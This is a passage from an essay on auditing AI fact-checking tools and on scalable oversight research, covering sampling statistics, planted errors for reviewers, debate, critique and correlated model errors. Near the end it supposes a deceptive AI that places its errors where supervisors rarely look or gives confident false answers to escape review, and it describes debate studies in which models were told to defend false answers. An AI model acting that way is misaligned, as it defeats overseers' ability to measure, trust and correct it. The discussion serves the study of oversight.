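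Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another. *Fact-check?* cites a study in which three of them rated the same 188 posts and agreed 59.3% of the time. Grok-3, a 2025 model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. A test that counted every disagreement as an AI error would have given Grok an error rate of about 42%, though it agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as a fourth fact-checker might have.

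A second reader should therefore review each disagreement between the AI and the archive before anyone counts it as the AI's mistake, preferably without knowing which answer came from the AI. They should also review some of the cases where the two agree, since both can be wrong. Cases that two editors still can't settle belong in a separate column.

### Sampling after delegation

Once the AI is in use, the team checks a random sample of its results. Software should pick the sample, because people tend to pick items that look interesting. The person checking should do each task without seeing the AI's answer, then compare the two answers.

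The arithmetic behind Lijo's rule of thumb is short. If the AI gets a share p of items wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all right is

> (1 − p)^n

If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 items is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A team that checks 300 items and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. Under the rule of three, dividing three by the error limit gives the number of error-free items needed, which is 60 for a limit of 5% and 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

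Samples are often not clean. The limit then rises faster than many people expect:

| Errors in 300 items | Error rate in the sample | True rate is below this, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

At two minutes an item, checking 300 items takes ten hours, which a small team might spread over two months. Spreading them out is better anyway, because 300 posts from one afternoon may all concern the same event in the same language, which makes the result a poor guide to how the AI will perform the next week. For the same reason, good results on English posts don't show that the AI is reliable on Yoruba ones.

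The sample has to include what the AI discarded, where an error rate within the 1% limit can still mean many missed claims. The monitoring system that finds 900 claims worth checking a day also discards 98,200 sentences. If 1% of those were worth checking, it would miss 982 claims a day. So even if a sample of 300 discards contains no errors, the system's recall (the share of claims worth checking that it finds) could still be as low as about 48%.

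The team can learn more by testing the system on claims that staff found in other ways. If the system flags all of 60 such claims, its recall on claims of that kind is probably above 95%. The team can also read extra items that scored just below the cut-off, where mistakes are most likely, as long as it keeps them out of the random sample.

### When the model changes

An audit applies to one version of one system. The AI that DeVerna and colleagues tested in 2023 recognised 15% of true headlines, while the ones that He and colleagues tested recognised 80% to 91%. The headlines and set-ups also differed, but a team still relying on the older result would be refusing help it could use. Newer versions can also be worse, as with the speech recognisers that became much less accurate on some accents.

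A new prompt or a different search engine also counts as a change. Companies sometimes update a chatbot without notice, so it makes sense to run a small fixed set of cases every week. Thirty cases are enough to notice a large rise in errors. If the error rate had jumped to 10%, the AI would get all thirty right only 4% of the time. But thirty are too few to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Detecting that takes a new full audit, which the team should do before it relies on the new version for anything it doesn't review.

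### Testing the reviewer

When a person reviews the AI's work before publication, the errors that reach the public are the ones the reviewer missed, and the AI's own error rate doesn't show how many there are. A team can find out how often reviewers miss errors by planting some in drafts that are known to be right. Each draft gets one change, such as altering a year, substituting a street that looks similar, removing a "not", or deleting a source that contradicted the verdict. These drafts then go into the normal queue. Reviewers should know that planted errors exist but not where they are, and the publishing system has to block all the altered drafts in case reviewers miss the errors.

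If a reviewer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 63% to 90%. In the cost test's example, delegation was more accurate than a person only when the catch rate was above 70%, so this team would need to plant more errors to be sure its rate is that high. The team can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors the reviewer misses. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and found 40 real ones last month probably missed about ten.

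That estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Swapped years are easy to plant but also fairly easy to catch, so omissions should make up a good part of the set. The best source of examples is the team's own list of past mistakes.

Planted errors also help keep reviewers from getting bored and losing attention. If an AI gets one draft in a hundred wrong, a reviewer who reads 80 drafts a day has a 45% chance of seeing no errors that day. After a week of this, the reviewer may start to skim. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they had stopped checking AI output because it was usually right. This is a reason to expect more over-reliance at work than in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was wrong half the time and people had good reason to stay alert.

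A team can learn how quickly its reviewers tire by comparing the share of AI errors they catch in the first and last hours of a shift. If that share drops sharply after an hour, working in shorter sessions or reviewing fewer items, starting with the riskiest, would help more than reminding them again to be careful.

### Keeping the skill

All of these checks need people who can still do the work themselves, and using AI may not keep them in practice. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test in which 80 people judged news pictures with headlines. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% while they discussed the items with an AI, but went back to 60% on new items without it, so they had not learned to make better judgments on their own.

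*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, examined whether people became less accurate without AI after using it. It followed 67 lay people through three sessions over four weeks, testing them before, during and after talking to an AI in each session. The AI raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when they judged new items without it straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline was in spotting fakes.

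That result is weak evidence that people lost a skill. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points, a difference that could be chance. If people had forgotten how to spot fakes, their accuracy should have fallen clearly there too. The researchers suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the drop. Everyone in the study used the AI, so there was no comparison group. The researchers also removed the items the AI got wrong, which gave participants little reason to think for themselves.

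Fact-checkers have far more training than these participants, so they may lose less. But four weeks is short, and a junior who joins a team where agents do the searching may never learn to search. A sensible precaution is to have everyone do perhaps one case in twenty entirely by hand, including the complete search. This adds less work than it seems, because the audit already needs those cases to provide fresh answers to test the AI against and to measure how long the work takes people and how often they get it wrong.

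## What these findings mean for the design of scalable oversight

Most of the checks described so far rely on someone who could do the task by hand if necessary. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where nobody can. Some fact-checkers already face such cases, for example when a team that speaks no Yoruba has to judge a Yoruba translation.

It is hard to test whether a method of oversight works when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers get around this with sandwiching, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) traces to a 2021 proposal by Cotra. They choose questions that experts can answer and on which the AI knows more than the non-experts who supervise it. The non-experts can use the AI's help but can't ask the experts, who only mark the results. For example, an English speaker could use AI to work out whether the man in the Nigerian video blamed a husband or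 a vehicle, and a Yoruba speaker could then check the answer. A method that works in such tests might also work where no expert exists.

The person and the AI together should do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. If the AI alone would have been more accurate than the pair, the person is lowering overall accuracy.

### Splitting the task, criticising the answer and debating it

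Decomposition means splitting a question into parts that a person can check. If the claim is that a town's hospital treated forty people injured in an attack, the parts might be whether the hospital issued a statement, how many patients the statement mentions, what injuries they had and when they were treated. Someone who couldn't investigate the attack can still check each part by looking for the statement and reading it.

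In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine parts each and pass the parts on which it had low confidence to lay people. This raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that required a web search, though the test included at most 30 such questions. It made no difference on three tests of detecting deception. There, the model had split up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A fact-checking team could make the same mistake by confirming the hospital, the number and the date without checking whether somebody staged the video.

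In AI critique, a second model looks for faults in the first one's work. If a draft dates a 40-second video to March 2024, the critic might object that the older upload matches only the first 31 seconds. A person can then play both files to check the objection.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a strict version of critique on 300 real claims. Two AI roles proposed findings with quotations, and ordinary software confirmed that each quotation was in the source. An AI auditor then judged what each quotation showed, without knowing what it was supposed to prove. Fixed rules determined whether the surviving findings led to a verdict, and which one. On its own, this procedure got 153 to 164 claims right, while a single small model got 186, because the procedure gave no verdict on almost half the claims. Replacing the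 single model's verdict wherever the procedure reached one raised the total to 195. But asking the small model five times and taking the majority answer got 196 right at a similar cost. The models were all fairly small, so the result may not hold for the best ones, but it is a good reason to compare any elaborate system of critics with a majority vote from one model.

In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right. One might argue that the video is old and produce the 2024 upload, while the other replies that the upload lacks the video's last nine seconds. The person doesn't have to find either fact. The method assumes that exposing a lie is easier than defending one.

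### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

In the experiment most relevant to fact-checkers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had both people and an AI check whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users were accurate. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict, repeating the process 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

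The AI was right more often than the lay people, even when several of them voted on each sentence. On that comparison alone, the people would seem unnecessary. But the researchers accepted the AI's verdict only where its confidence was above 62%, and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. The last row and the error counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

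| Sentences | AI right | People's majority right | AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 236 |
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% | 111 |
| 1,638 with higher AI confidence | 92% | 82% | 125 |

People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on about 15% of the sentences, so using their answers for those sentences raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain on new sentences might be slightly smaller.

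More than half of the AI's errors were in sentences that this method never sends to a person. Even if people had correctly judged all 280 sentences sent to them, the combined accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of AI help on the low-confidence sentences. Without help, individuals correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences the AI had got right and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. When they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose to 79.3% on the sentences the AI had got right and hardly changed, at 64.0%, on those it had got wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on the sentences the AI had got right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people on those it had got wrong. Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of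 help that clearly improved overall accuracy.

With this help and several votes per sentence, people got 84.5% of the 280 right, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may be due to practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, the raters had become much better at the task without help. Showing them evidence then made no significant difference to their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Professional fact-checkers are probably more like these practised raters, so a newsroom shouldn't assume that an assistant that helps trainees will also help senior staff.

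Two follow-up studies with more varied questions found little benefit from dividing the work. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3% on 952 questions, a difference of about four answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions and 416 raters. The AI scored 65.3% and groups of three people scored 62.5%. But on 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so choosing whichever answer was right each time would have scored 78.0%.

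Unfortunately, it is hard to know which source to choose. The accuracy of a combined system is

> AI's accuracy + share of answers people correct − share of answers people spoil

Both shares are out of all the questions and count only cases that the system sends to people. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

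The AI's help also made people worse at correcting its mistakes. When people saw three possible answers with reasons, their accuracy on questions the AI had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On a set of factual questions, their overall accuracy fell by 26.3 points, probably in part because the assistant had no search engine. The researchers didn't assign people to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

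### Debates about facts

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. For each claim, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. Judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debates and 70.1% afterwards. With a single AI adviser, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

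The ten-point difference in final accuracy doesn't show that debate is better than an ordinary chatbot. The researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, and a good chatbot with a search engine is wrong much less often than that. Sessions also took about 11 minutes each, and judges were still wrong about three claims in ten.

In a newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to debate little-known scientific topics. They chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. With two possible answers, guessing would have scored 50%. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged these debates, too few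 to rule out that their final accuracy was no better than guessing.

AI judges benefited less consistently. When the researchers gave them no beliefs to hold, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. People who discussed a debate in groups were no more accurate afterwards, and panels of three identical AI judges got worse when they had to reach a consensus. An editor who wants several opinions on a draft should therefore collect each one before the discussion starts.

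In the DeepMind study, a one-round debate didn't improve accuracy. It avoided over-reliance, but perhaps only because people ignored it, since it was twice as long as any other kind of help. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly. For a newsroom, debate looks most promising when each side can produce documents the editor hasn't seen, and least so when both sides are interpreting the same blurry frame.

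### Which cases to give to people

Average accuracy is a poor basis for dividing work between people and AI, because people improved the DeepMind results on a task where the AI was better on average. The cost test suggests dividing it by how easily a person can check the AI's result. A person can easily check a street that the AI proposes, but not the sentences that a monitoring system discards.

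The experiments support this rule only indirectly, because they sorted cases by confidence or content, not by how easy the answer was to check. The rule can also mislead, because a claim may look easy to check when the AI has found one clear document, even though a later document corrects it. A newsroom could test the rule by marking in advance which claims a single source should settle. It could then plant errors, including missing sources, in drafts about both kinds of claim and see whether reviewers catch more of them in the drafts that looked easy to check.

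Sending people the cases that look hard to them is an unreliable way to divide work with AI. In The Paper's geolocation test, the AI tools had more trouble with the photo that looked easiest than with most of the others. On factual questions, Xu and colleagues found that people did well when one search would find the answer, while AI did well when the answer took several steps. A newsroom that sent every multi-step claim to its staff because it looked difficult might be sending them the claims on which AI has the greatest advantage.

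Shi and colleagues had a language model decide from each question's content whether a person or the AI should answer it, using earlier findings about people's strengths. Compared with a rule based on how consistently the AI answered, this caught more of the AI errors that people could correct, but it also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

An AI's confidence predicts its accuracy better on some tasks than on others. In the DeepMind study, the AI was usually more accurate when it was more confident, but on Xu and colleagues' deception tests, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A team therefore has to use its own past cases to measure how well confidence predicts accuracy for each kind of claim. It also has to keep auditing a random sample of the confident answers, or it will miss errors like the 125 in the DeepMind study.

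### Evidence that a reviewer can inspect

An AI's answer can be accurate even when the reasons it gives are unsound, as Talreja and colleagues found with geolocation. People who reward an AI for its explanations may therefore be rewarding invented ones. An oversight system should have the AI provide evidence the reviewer can open, such as a passage, a map or a dated file, and should show that evidence before the AI's verdict or without the verdict.

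The DeepMind results are the best support for this, although the benefit disappeared once the raters had practised. Pavlíček and colleagues found another limit. Software had confirmed every quotation behind their system's verdicts, yet 19% to 23% of the verdicts were wrong. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, they still got verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been right from memory, but the passages didn't support them.

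Reviewers can use evidence better when the question is narrow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AIs should reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can verify, instead of trying to win a debate. Two AIs that disagree about the date of the 40-second video might agree that the answer depends on whether the last nine seconds appear in any earlier upload. An editor can check any upload the AIs find for those nine seconds, but if the AIs find none, the editor still has to search.

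### How much agreement between models is worth

It is tempting to treat three chatbots that give the same answer as three witnesses, but models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a group of AI judges provides with this formula:

> equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel of n judges is equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the average correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide). GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller open models had a correlation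 of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, look at the case that matters most to a fact-checker, when two models both accept a false claim. If the first wrongly accepts a share p of false claims and the second a share q, then

> share that both accept = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

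Suppose a team checks 1,000 false claims with two models that each wrongly accept 100 of them. If their errors are independent, both models accept ten of the claims, so the second catches 90 of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both accept 55, and the second catches only 45. In tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim.

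A majority vote among models doesn't reliably correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they were more likely to share their errors.

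Repeated answers do have some value. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, asking one small model five times produced a net gain of ten correct verdicts, presumably by averaging out random errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding weaker models to a group of leading ones roughly doubled the amount of independent evidence, though the three leading models alone still had the more accurate majority vote on one of two tests. When models disagree, a person should review the case.

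A person is a more independent check on a model than another leading model is. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the correlation between errors was 0.41 for a person and a model and 0.60 for two models. People can easily lose that independence once they see the AI's answers. The best way to check a location is with a satellite image, and the best way to check the number of injured is to call the hospital, because neither source depends on what the first model read.

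### Where fact-checking stops being a good model

Investigators can often establish the truth later, as Full Fact did in Temboro. Once the correct answers are known, a team can calculate error rates, choose a confidence threshold and tell good reviewers from bad ones. Jain and colleagues expect expert answers to become harder to collect as AI improves, and point out that questions of moral reasoning may already have none. Without known answers, a team could still measure how often its reviewers agree with the AI, but high agreement might only mean that the reviewers had started to defer to it.

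Better AI may also leave people with fewer errors they can correct. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of their tests of dividing work between people and AI because the AI already got 98.3% of them right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which supervision became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger, even in debate, which did best of the four.

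Another difference is that most AI errors in fact-checking aren't strategic. A model that confuses two streets does so by mistake, so its past errors are a reasonable guide to its future ones. A deceptive system could put its errors where its supervisors rarely look, or give false answers with high confidence so that nobody reviewed them. Error rates from ordinary cases would then be a poor guide to the cases that mattered.

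The debate experiments include some deliberate persuasion, since the researchers told an AI to defend a false answer. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a single adviser argued for a false answer against a judge who had started out right, only 49.3% of these judges kept the right answer. But the advisers were following instructions in a short conversation, and the researchers knew which ones were wrong. Investigators face people who plant false evidence, and AI tools have had little testing against them. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated agents for open-source investigation only under benign conditions.

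The most important difference is that fact-checkers can check an AI's claims against outside evidence. They can compare a building with a satellite image, find the original upload or phone a witness. People overseeing future AI work may have no such evidence. If an AI proposes a way to train a more powerful system safely, there may be no archive to search, and supervisors may have to decide whether the proposal is safe to try before they can test it.

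Some of that work will still have parts that people can check. Shi and colleagues suggest having AI produce evidence, tests and smaller tasks that let people assess answers they couldn't have reached themselves. An AI that proposes a training method could predict the results of a small experiment, and another team could run it. A correct prediction would be evidence about the small experiment, but people would still have to judge whether the larger system would behave the same way.
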